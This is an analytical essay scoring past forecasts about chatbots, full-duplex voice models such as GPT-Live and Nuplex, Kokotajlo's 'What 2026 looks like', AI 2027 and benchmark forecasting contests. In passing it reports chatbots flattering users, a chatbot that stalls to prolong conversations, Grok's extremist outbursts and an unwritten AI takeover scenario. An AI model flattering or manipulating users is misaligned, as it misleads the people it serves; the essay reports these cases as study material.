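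The reasons for the delay were safety, usability and capacity, which are all "grind" in Armstrong and Sotala's sense and had little to do with whether the model could converse. The one-month error is much smaller than the errors of many years in older chatbot forecasts.

### Models that listen while they speak

GPT-4o's voice mode still took turns, waiting for the user to stop talking before replying. A pause for thought or background noise could therefore make it start talking at the wrong moment, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges. Full-duplex models don't need a separate turn detector.

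Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai introduced in 2024, was one of the first models for real-time spoken conversation. NVIDIA credits models like Moshi with making conversation feel natural, but notes that they offered only one voice and one role. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes NVIDIA's model of the same name, which lets a developer choose both. According to The Decoder, raters gave PersonaPlex 3.90 for the naturalness of its dialogue, compared with 3.72 for Google's Gemini Live and 3.11 for Moshi. NVIDIA ran this comparison itself, and the lead over Gemini is small.

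Full-duplex conversation reached a mass audience on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI began to replace ChatGPT's voice mode with GPT-Live for both paying and free users. More than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. GPT-Live works roughly like this:

1. Sound from the user's microphone streams into the voice model all the time, including while the model is speaking.
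2. Many times per second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool.
3. If a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, the voice model passes it to a stronger language model and keeps the conversation going.
4. When the answer comes back, the voice model works it into what it is saying.

The third step eases the trade-off between speed and reasoning, because separate models can handle the talking and the reasoning. It can't remove the wait altogether. Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so their team also prepared the stronger model before the user had asked anything.

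By their account, much of the work was outside the model. The team cut the network round trips needed to open a connection from six to one. Before the launch, it ran GPT-Live alongside the old voice mode on a share of real conversations, without letting users hear it. Long calls strained the system's memory, and calls routed to distant data centres were delayed at several points. Short laboratory tests had revealed few of these faults.

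Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, took a similar approach with a model that can also interject when it sees something relevant. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) reports that the model led other voice models on tests of interaction but trailed GPT-Realtime-2 at its strongest setting on tests of intelligence.

### How the new systems measure up

The main benchmark for real-time spoken conversation, Full Duplex Bench, tests whether a model waits through pauses, takes its turn promptly, handles interruptions and copes with sounds such as "mhmm". OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live scores 30 percentage points higher on it than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI voice model. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than older turn-based systems.

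At launch, OpenAI published no figure for GPT-Live's delay on a real phone. Agora, a company that sells networks for live audio and video, measured it the next day. *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) describes how Agora's engineers played recorded speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth and measured the delays from the sound waves. They ran each test 30 times on GPT-Live and on the voice modes it replaced. The oldest mode, the chain of three models, took about five seconds to reply. The table compares the other two.

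| Measure | Advanced Voice Mode (turn-based) | GPT-Live (full-duplex) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical delay before the first sound | about 1.3 s | about 1.1 s |
| Delay that one reply in ten exceeded | 2.3 s | about 1.2 s |
| Time to fall silent when the user interrupted | about 0.9 s | about 1.4 s |
| Stopped by mistake for background speech | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Answered voices that were not addressing it | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
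| Extra delay when the network lost 10% of the data | 2.4 s | 0.3 s |

GPT-Live's typical reply came only a fifth of a second sooner than the old mode's, but its delays varied much less, and Agora argues that users experience this consistency as natural. GPT-Live took longer to stop talking because it waited to determine whether the user meant to interrupt, while the old mode reacted faster but often misjudged this.

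The four answers to other people's voices are a new kind of mistake, in which GPT-Live recognized the speech correctly but responded as if it were being addressed. With only 30 trials, the true rate in that setting could be from about 4% to 31%, but even the low figure would be annoying in a shared office. The delay figures also make GPT-Live seem slightly faster than it is, because a remark such as "let me check that" counts as the start of a reply. Agora did not measure how long the real answer took.

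In these tests, the turn-based voice mode on a phone took about four times as long to reply as the 320 milliseconds that OpenAI announced in 2024. The most likely reason is that the phone test included the wait for silence, the network delay and the playback. However, OpenAI did not explain how it had measured its figure, and the model behind the voice mode may have changed in the two years between. A forecast of replies "within half a second" should therefore specify when timing starts and stops.

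Some models are considerably faster than GPT-Live. Renascence's *NVIDIA's NemotronLabs VoiceChat 11B cuts voice AI latency to 448ms* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NVIDIA released a full-duplex model with a 448-millisecond delay. Speed alone isn't the goal, though, because a model can also reply sooner than a person would.

### Emma and the 89% figure

On 9 November 2026 the Seattle company Nuance Labs introduced Emma, a chatbot with a moving face that users talk to by video. Emma runs on Nuplex 1.0, a full-duplex model that watches and listens while it speaks, and has the face and voice of the actress Courtney Goffney. A second character, Nora, followed on 17 November. *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* (Fox, 2026) reports that by 23 November people had held more than a million conversations with the company's characters, totalling 100,000 hours. The conversations averaged about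 six minutes, slightly longer than one of Turing's imitation games.

Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) reports that Nuplex's timing overlapped with people's 89% of the time, compared with 35% for the next closest system. The company took 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations and compared when each system began its reply with when the person in the recording had answered. Open models such as Moshi and PersonaPlex usually replied sooner than Nuplex, and GPT-Live and Gemini Live replied later.

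The company's chart appears to show the shared area under two curves, one for people's delays and one for the system's. A high overlap then means that short, medium and long pauses are about as common in Nuplex's speech as in people's, but not that they come in the right places. Suppose a person answers "Are you hungry?" after 0.1 seconds and "Why did you leave your job?" after 0.9. A system that swapped these two delays would have a perfect overlap but sound odd both times. News reports turned the overlap figure into a claim that the timing matches people's almost 90% of the time, which sounds as if nine replies in ten came at the right moment.

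The comparison with rivals is also uneven. Nuance Labs notes that it reached GPT-Live and Gemini Live over the internet, so their delays include network time. People's replies cluster within a few hundred milliseconds, so an extra 200 milliseconds can move much of a rival's curve out of the overlap with the human one. The result therefore deserves less weight as a ranking, but it is still a real advance in one respect, because the company asked when a person would reply instead of how fast a machine can.

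Emma's faults are easier to see when people use it. *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) describes a video in which Emma malfunctions after someone asks for the letter A a hundred times. The company admits that its first users found Emma amazing and a little unsettling, often both at once.

Other systems use video input poorly. *VideoFDB* covers 11 kinds of behaviour in natural video calls and identifies two recurring faults, "captioning collapse" and "visual-stream ignorance". The first presumably means that a model describes the picture when it should be conversing, and the second that it ignores the picture. GPT-Live did not support video at launch.

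### Which forecasts came true

How accurate the forecasts were depends on what counts as real-time conversation. OpenAI demonstrated fluent spoken conversation in May 2024 and released it to most paying users that September. Full-duplex conversation also existed in 2024, but it reached ChatGPT's users only in July 2026. No system yet takes turns as well as a person, which would require timing each reply to suit the question, stopping promptly when interrupted, and recognizing when a remark is meant for somebody else. GPT-Live still falls short on the last two, and Nuance Labs' overlap figure isn't enough to show whether reply timing has reached that level.

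| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eslambolchi, 2015: a conversational interface | 2020 | Met late, in 2024, on a reasonable reading |
| Tuffley, 2016: people rely on assistants that speak naturally | 2021–2026 | Cannot be scored, but the technology arrived in time |
| Experts in Lauria, about 2022: voice bots dominate customer service | 2025–2027 | Still open, but unlikely |
| Suleyman, 2023: interactive AI makes its presence felt | 2024 | Met on time for speech |
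| Fox, 2026: video chatbots pass for real people | Perhaps 2027 | Still open |

In 2020 assistants such as Siri could recognise speech and talk back, but they rarely managed more than three exchanges. Eslambolchi's forecast was therefore about four years too early, or six if conversation has to be full-duplex. He was also wrong about the method. He had wanted the field to move away from systems that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of data, but those systems solved the problem. Lebrun's doubt was also wrong, because GPT-4o came from one company and did the whole job in one model.

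Tuffley's wide window helped him, because a forecast of five years made in 2016 would have missed, while ten years left ample time. But the 150 million weekly users of voice and dictation include people who only dictate messages, and the figure doesn't show that people rely on their assistants.

Suleyman's forecast did best and had the shortest horizon. It was also the least risky, since speech recognition, language models and synthetic voices all existed when he made it, and "make its presence felt" is an easy test to pass. His other prediction, about giving the AI a goal and letting it act, took longer to come true for voice users. Uberti and Malkani describe a feature launched in August 2026 that lets people control a computer by talking to ChatGPT. The commentators who thought true interactivity was several years away were also right, if they meant conversation without fixed turns.

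The forecast for customer service runs to 2027. For it to come true, voice bots would have to become the main form of service at most organisations within about a year. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since OpenAI charges businesses five cents a minute ($3 an hour) for GPT-Live, plus the cost of the model that does the reasoning. But Gartner's survey of early 2026 found that customers were using company chatbots no more than in 2022.

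Fox forecasts that video chatbots could become virtually indistinguishable from real people, perhaps as early as 2027. Because of the "perhaps", the forecast wouldn't be wrong if this took longer, but a three-party Turing test over video calls could still show whether it had happened. The chatbot would have to claim to be a person, which Nuance Labs currently refuses to let its characters do.

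## A five-year account of chatbots written in 2021

Most forecasts about chatbots are a sentence or two long, but *What 2026 looks like* (2021) goes through 2022 to 2026 a year at a time and gives chatbots a major role. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote it for a workshop on short scenarios. He published it in August 2021, nearly sixteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Only a few weeks of 2026 remain, so readers can now check nearly all of it.

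### Writing the future one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the most realistic version of 2022 he could, treated it as settled, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and so on. Working forwards makes a writer ask at each step what people would do with the technology they already have. Many writers instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. Kokotajlo found the process humbling. He sometimes kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

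The method can also raise questions nobody has asked. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026) about the essay, Kokotajlo said he only thought to ask how chatbots would describe themselves when the story reached that point.

So much detail makes the story as a whole almost certain to be wrong. The probability of a sequence of events is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

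Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and the fair way to score it is one statement at a time. Even if each of ten events in a story has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

He never published the boldest part, a draft for 2027 in which AI takes over from humans. He explained in a later comment on the essay that he left it unfinished because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write. The essay's good reputation therefore rests on its forecasts for the years before 2027.

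### Eleven statements about chatbots and language models

The table uses Collier's interview and two other reviews. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores the statements for 2022 to 2024. Nardo reviewed the whole essay this December in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026). The user numbers come from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) and Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

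| Year | Statement | What happened | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | They already did in 2021, and ChatGPT arrived in November 2022 | Kokotajlo | Met on time, but easy |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers this within a year or so | Training cost over $100 million, and OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by December | Collier | Met on time |
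| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5×10²⁵ calculations | Grok-2 took about 3×10²⁵ | *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* | Met on time |
| 2024 | Chatbots have already won most of their users, and growth slows | ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025 | Tech.eu | Not met |
| 2024 | AI propaganda is widespread and increasingly effective | There was some, apparently much less than he feared | Collier | Probably not met |
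| 2025 | Developers make models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models and agents work this way | Collier | Met on time |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was a machine | Collier | Met early, with that caveat |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious tasks | Coding agents in particular became a large business | Collier | Met on time |
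| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users | OpenAI | Met early |
| 2026 | The internet is split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | It is not | Nardo | Not met |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk about their pains, pleasures and political wishes | Some discuss their feelings, but few make demands | Collier | Partly met |

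The essay was a little too optimistic about 2022. Kokotajlo later said he had expected the chatbots available to the public that December to be somewhat better than they were. For later years, the essay more often underestimated what models could do. It predicted that in 2024, models that write notes to themselves while working would drift into gibberish, but in September of that year OpenAI released o1, which reasoned usefully in this way.

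The verdict on propaganda has the weakest evidence. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but also that the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone realising. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and the platforms share little data. A subtle campaign would also be hard to detect from a chatbot's answers, because each answer might look reasonable. Researchers would have to measure whether users' opinions changed.

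### What chatbots say about their feelings

The essay's most unusual forecast was "chatbot class consciousness". Kokotajlo expected users to ask chatbots millions of times a day what it was like to be one, and companies to train them to give the answers people liked. Because a flat denial of feelings would bore users, chatbots would learn to describe what they found painful, complain that the system was rigged, and wish for a utopia shared by humans and machines. Companies that disliked this would settle for a warning that the subject was speculative, with links to research.

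Companies now differ in how they present their chatbots. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI presents its chatbot more as a tool. Collier notes that Anthropic does not want to force Claude to deny having feelings, in case the denial is or becomes false. The nearest thing to the essay's political chatbots was "spiralism", a set of mystical ideas about AI that spread through some users' conversations in 2025, though Collier thought it was not quite a match.

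Nardo counts the forecast as correct, but reduces it to the claim that chatbots talk about their feelings and companies shape what they say. Kokotajlo calls his own forecast partly right and partly wrong, which fits the original better. But he too remembers it a little generously, since he told Collier he had predicted that companies would begin by making chatbots deny having feelings. In the essay, chatbots begin by giving all sorts of inconsistent answers, and only some companies try to stop them from claiming feelings.

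### How reviewers scored the essay

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* found 7 of 9 statements completely correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Overall, 19 of 35 (54%) were completely correct, and the essay's accuracy fell with each year. The review's printed totals are slightly wrong. They list eight partly correct statements and six wrong ones, but the review's rows add up to nine and seven.

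The reviewer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, with a few web searches. Each statement got 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. The difficulty score matters because some statements were as vague as "the hype is building". Every statement that scored zero for correctness had a difficulty of at least 3, so the essay was clearly wrong only on harder predictions. Its average for correctness was 1.43, against 0.82 for Isaac Asimov under the same system, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

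*Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, went further in its praise, saying "He got it all right." Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, immediately took some of this back and listed errors about chip exports, the game Diplomacy and propaganda. Alexander had by then joined Kokotajlo's next forecasting project. The reviewer who found 54% also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, another of Kokotajlo's colleagues. Most of the people who have graded the essay have some connection to Kokotajlo, though that doesn't make their scores wrong.

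Reviewers disagree about whether models stopped growing in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists the forecast that nothing substantially bigger would appear that year among the essay's most impressive. Collier considers it a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The answer may depend on whether a model counts when its developer trains it or when the public gets it. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI presumably did much of the training in 2024. A year later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run. (Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, which had hired him the year after the essay.)

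The overall pattern is much less disputed. Nardo concludes that the technical forecasts held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not, and the 2025 review gives the same impression.

### Errors of timing, mechanism and emphasis

Some forecasts were wrong only about the date. The milestone in the game Diplomacy came three years early, as did the audience of hundreds of millions. The essay put the contest between the United States and China over chips in 2024, but American export restrictions began in late 2022. It also forecast that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. Of seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The essay forecast a new shortage for 2026, but the current shortage is a continuation of the earlier one.

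Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would make agents. He expected them to train language models on games. Playing Diplomacy would teach the models to pursue goals through conversation, and the same training would produce assistants that could play video games with their owners and chat about the game. Developers did combine language models with the trial-and-error training that had worked for games, but they used it on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side. Playing a video game requires a model to process many images, which is expensive, and few people would pay much more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft. Each year of the story builds on the one before, so this mistake about 2025 also affected the account of 2026.

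Kokotajlo made a similar error when he expected competition for users to determine what chatbots would say about feelings. Collier argues that the people who developed Claude and Grok at first acted on their convictions, and Kokotajlo agrees that he probably gave market forces too much weight.

The essay also gave too much space to propaganda and censorship, which fill much of 2024 and 2026, and too little to programming, which barely appears apart from an assistant that builds a personal website. Coding agents were the first to earn substantial revenue. The AI Futures Project notes that general assistants struggled to attract users in 2025, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September. Persuasion did become a problem, but in a form the essay treats as trivial. In its version of 2024, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations starts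 stalling, and its developers quickly correct it. Flattery of users turned out to be harder to remove, and Kokotajlo now sees it as closer to the real danger than chatbots that argue for a political party.

### Why it beat the shorter forecasts

Kokotajlo based his story on measured trends. He adjusted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of how quickly training would become cheaper. In the essay, better methods cut the computing needed for a given model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, and cheaper hardware cuts the price of that computing tenfold. A model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 therefore costs $10 million in 2025. He could then ask what companies would do with larger models and cheaper training. Gartner had no comparable trend for the scripted chatbots of 2016.

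Kokotajlo was also cautious about what would happen outside the laboratory. He predicted that chatbots would be popular for years before they were useful, that most of the new apps of 2023 wouldn't work, and that economic growth in 2026 would be no faster than before. Gartner forecast how much work chatbots would do, which depends on customers and managers as well as software. When Kokotajlo made forecasts about society, they were about as inaccurate as Gartner's.

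The detail helped readers score his predictions, because they could mark a statement about Diplomacy wrong and one about training costs right. It probably also helped his reputation, since a story with dozens of statements will always contain some that turn out strikingly accurate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, similarly complains that nobody can properly measure how many of a story's details were right or how close they came.

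Kokotajlo was open about his uncertainty. A copy posted the day after publication is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, which suggests that he thought progress was about as likely to be faster than he described as slower. But he attached no probabilities to his statements, so they have no Brier score and can't be used to assess his calibration.

### Could it have been luck?

If enough people make forecasts, someone will do well by chance and be remembered for it. Getting 19 statements right does not rule out this explanation. Suppose a hundred people each make 35 statements, and each statement has a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others. Any one writer has about a 0.2% chance of getting 19 or more right, but the chance that at least one of the hundred does so is about 21%.

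But the statements aren't independent. A writer who correctly guesses that companies will keep enlarging language models gets several other statements right as a result. If the 35 statements amount to only seven separate guesses, with five statements depending on each, a writer's chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck rises to about 13%.

It is unclear how many rivals Kokotajlo had. The essay challenges critics to produce an account from 2021 that is as detailed and more accurate, and none of the reviews mentions one. Few people were writing such accounts, which makes it less likely that one proved accurate by luck, but also leaves nobody to compare him with. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

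A better test of his skill is whether he could forecast well again. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that he came 41st of 413 in a scored survey of forecasts for 2025, and 8th of the 138 people who answered before OpenAI released its o3 model. That suggests real skill, though other forecasters had it too. Expecting fast progress would not have been enough to do well. *2025 in AI predictions* records someone's forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, by the end of the year, but Gemini 3 Pro's high score was 37.2%.

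### AI 2027 and its first scorecards

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a successor to the 2021 essay, in April 2025. They wrote it period by period, like the essay, then threw out the first version and started again. The title comes from the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within each subject before averaging across subjects. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

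The scenario predicted that models would score 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also described advertisements for assistants that could order a burrito but that few people would use, which was a good description of ChatGPT agent, launched by OpenAI in July with an animation of it booking a trip. Finally, it predicted that chatbots would no longer have outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. The project concedes that the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler, may be a counterexample, though users' prompts were partly responsible.

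The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the lowest grade, 17%, went to the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point, and that it had grown from that lower base at roughly the expected rate. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means they overestimated how useful AI already was when they wrote the scenario.

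In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many recent AI forecasts with the results. Todd, who is not one of the scenario's authors, ranks the scenario among the most accurate but notes that it was too slow on revenue. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The clearest failures were again outside the laboratory. By mid-2026 the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had not risen as predicted.

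### Aschenbrenner's forecasts of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made bolder forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024. He called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected a race between the United States and China. Readers have published several scorecards. One from mid-2026 lists three of eight predictions as on track, including the growth of investment, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Claude did much of the research for this scorecard and for another from March, so the main items need checking against other sources.

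The prediction marked wrong was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. The AI Futures Project indirectly supports that verdict by putting the leading Chinese models only about seven months behind the American ones, since many Chinese companies let anyone download their models. Aschenbrenner's argument depended on the best models' secrets giving a lasting advantage, so a defender would need to say more than that those models are still proprietary.

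Revenue was his clearest miss in the March scorecard. He had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. But the deadline was still months away, and Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The forecast was met on time if it covers the whole industry, but not if a single company had to earn the money. His predicted date for general intelligence is about a year away.

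## Numerical forecasts of language-model performance, 2016 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner each gave only their own expectations. Since 2016, several surveys and contests have asked dozens or hundreds of people to predict dates or test scores or to give probabilities, which makes the errors much easier to measure. Most of these forecasts underestimated how quickly language models would improve, by decades in mathematics.

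### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. For each of 32 tasks, at least 24 researchers estimated when a machine would be able to do it. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and others gave the chance of success within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50% as the median forecast.

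Three of the tasks are close to what chatbots do. Nobody seems to have tested a machine on these tasks exactly as described, so the verdicts rely on the closest available evidence.

| Task | Median forecast | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | GPT-4's exam result, March 2023 | Met early, by about three years |
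| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | OpenAI's Whisper, September 2022 | Probably met on time or slightly early |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | An Australian bank's voice bot, 2025 | Probably not met |

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the top score on the Advanced Placement US History exam, an American high-school exam that includes essays. In 2016, plagiarism detectors looked for copied text, and a language model's essay is mostly not copied. Programs that try to detect AI writing came later. A strict judge could require the essay to pass those too, which would make the date harder to determine.

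OpenAI described Whisper's accuracy in transcribing English as approaching a person's. Speech in a noisy room full of different accents is harder to transcribe than most recordings used in such comparisons, so the forecast of 2024 may be about right.

The banking task required a machine to handle one-off requests, such as replacing a lost card, without annoying customers more than people do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot evidently did not manage this in 2025, since the bank had to reverse its job cuts. Another bank might have succeeded, but the failure suggests that the researchers were too optimistic about the only one of the three tasks that involved dealing with customers.

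All these dates are less precise than they look. According to Grace (2017), the median respondent thought machines would more likely than not be able to do either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on how the survey framed the question. The researchers surveyed also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of every job 122 years away. Yet a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. People who give such different answers to nearly the same question probably don't have a firm date in mind.

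A repeat of the survey in late 2019 found that researchers expected several of the near-term tasks sooner than before, but their forecast for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) puts the year by which they saw a 50% chance of it at 2060, compared with 2061 in the first survey.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

Benchmarks allow much more exact forecasts, because a score leaves little to interpret. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley organised a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

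Two of the four benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests for school students. The model has to write its own answer, so guessing rarely helps. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. Each question has four answer options, so guessing scores about 25%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

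| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The contestants had given a probability for every possible score, and both results fell in ranges they had considered very unlikely. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold, and one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

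Google published the MATH result, from its model Minerva, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the error was therefore partly due to chance. But Minerva's score was also close to what the contestants had forecast for three years later.

The contestants may have been careless, or hampered by Hypermind's website, which limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, estimated about a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but thought it would probably not have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety thought there was about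 a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

On a test of recognising images altered to fool the software, progress was somewhat slower than the contestants expected. They were too cautious about MATH because they had almost no trend to extend. Researchers had published results for only a couple of models, and the benchmark's creators had warned that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger. One reader of Steinhardt's review suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed just after their release. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The first score on a new benchmark may be low mainly because few people have tried to raise it.

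Forecasts made after the shock were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of that forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's contestants did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had an extra month of information.

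Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecast. It covered most of the sources of improvement on MATH but left out that developers usually train larger models on more data. Two results are too few to establish anyone's forecasting skill, though the written reasoning makes luck a less likely explanation.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier forecasting contests. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, including four about AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, as reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.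 QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad item is a yes-or-no event, so it has a simple Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the outcome is 1:

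Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

The worst possible score is 1, so the two groups look almost equally bad, although the experts considered the event nearly four times as likely. A bet on the event would have paid about 42 to 1 at the superforecasters' odds and about 11 to 1 at the experts' odds.

The olympiad miss alone could be bad luck, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. The other three results make bad luck less plausible, though the four results aren't independent, because all four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve.

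Some of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing about a recent result. The superforecasters' first forecast for MATH gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time of that forecast, and Steinhardt thinks that many of the superforecasters missed it. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt notes that they may have heard about Minerva in time.

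The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a simple habit of caution can't explain why they underestimated AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as machines actually removed.

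Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such algorithms predict well. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it was better than extending the trend.

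This result is humbling for forecasters, but it doesn't help much with predicting the olympiad result. Assuming no change would have ruled out a gold medal, and extrapolating a trend requires a series of earlier scores. Participants' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship to their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100, so a good record over three years is weak evidence about forecasts for the rest of the century.

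### Seven forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares the median forecasts with the results.

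| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
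| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
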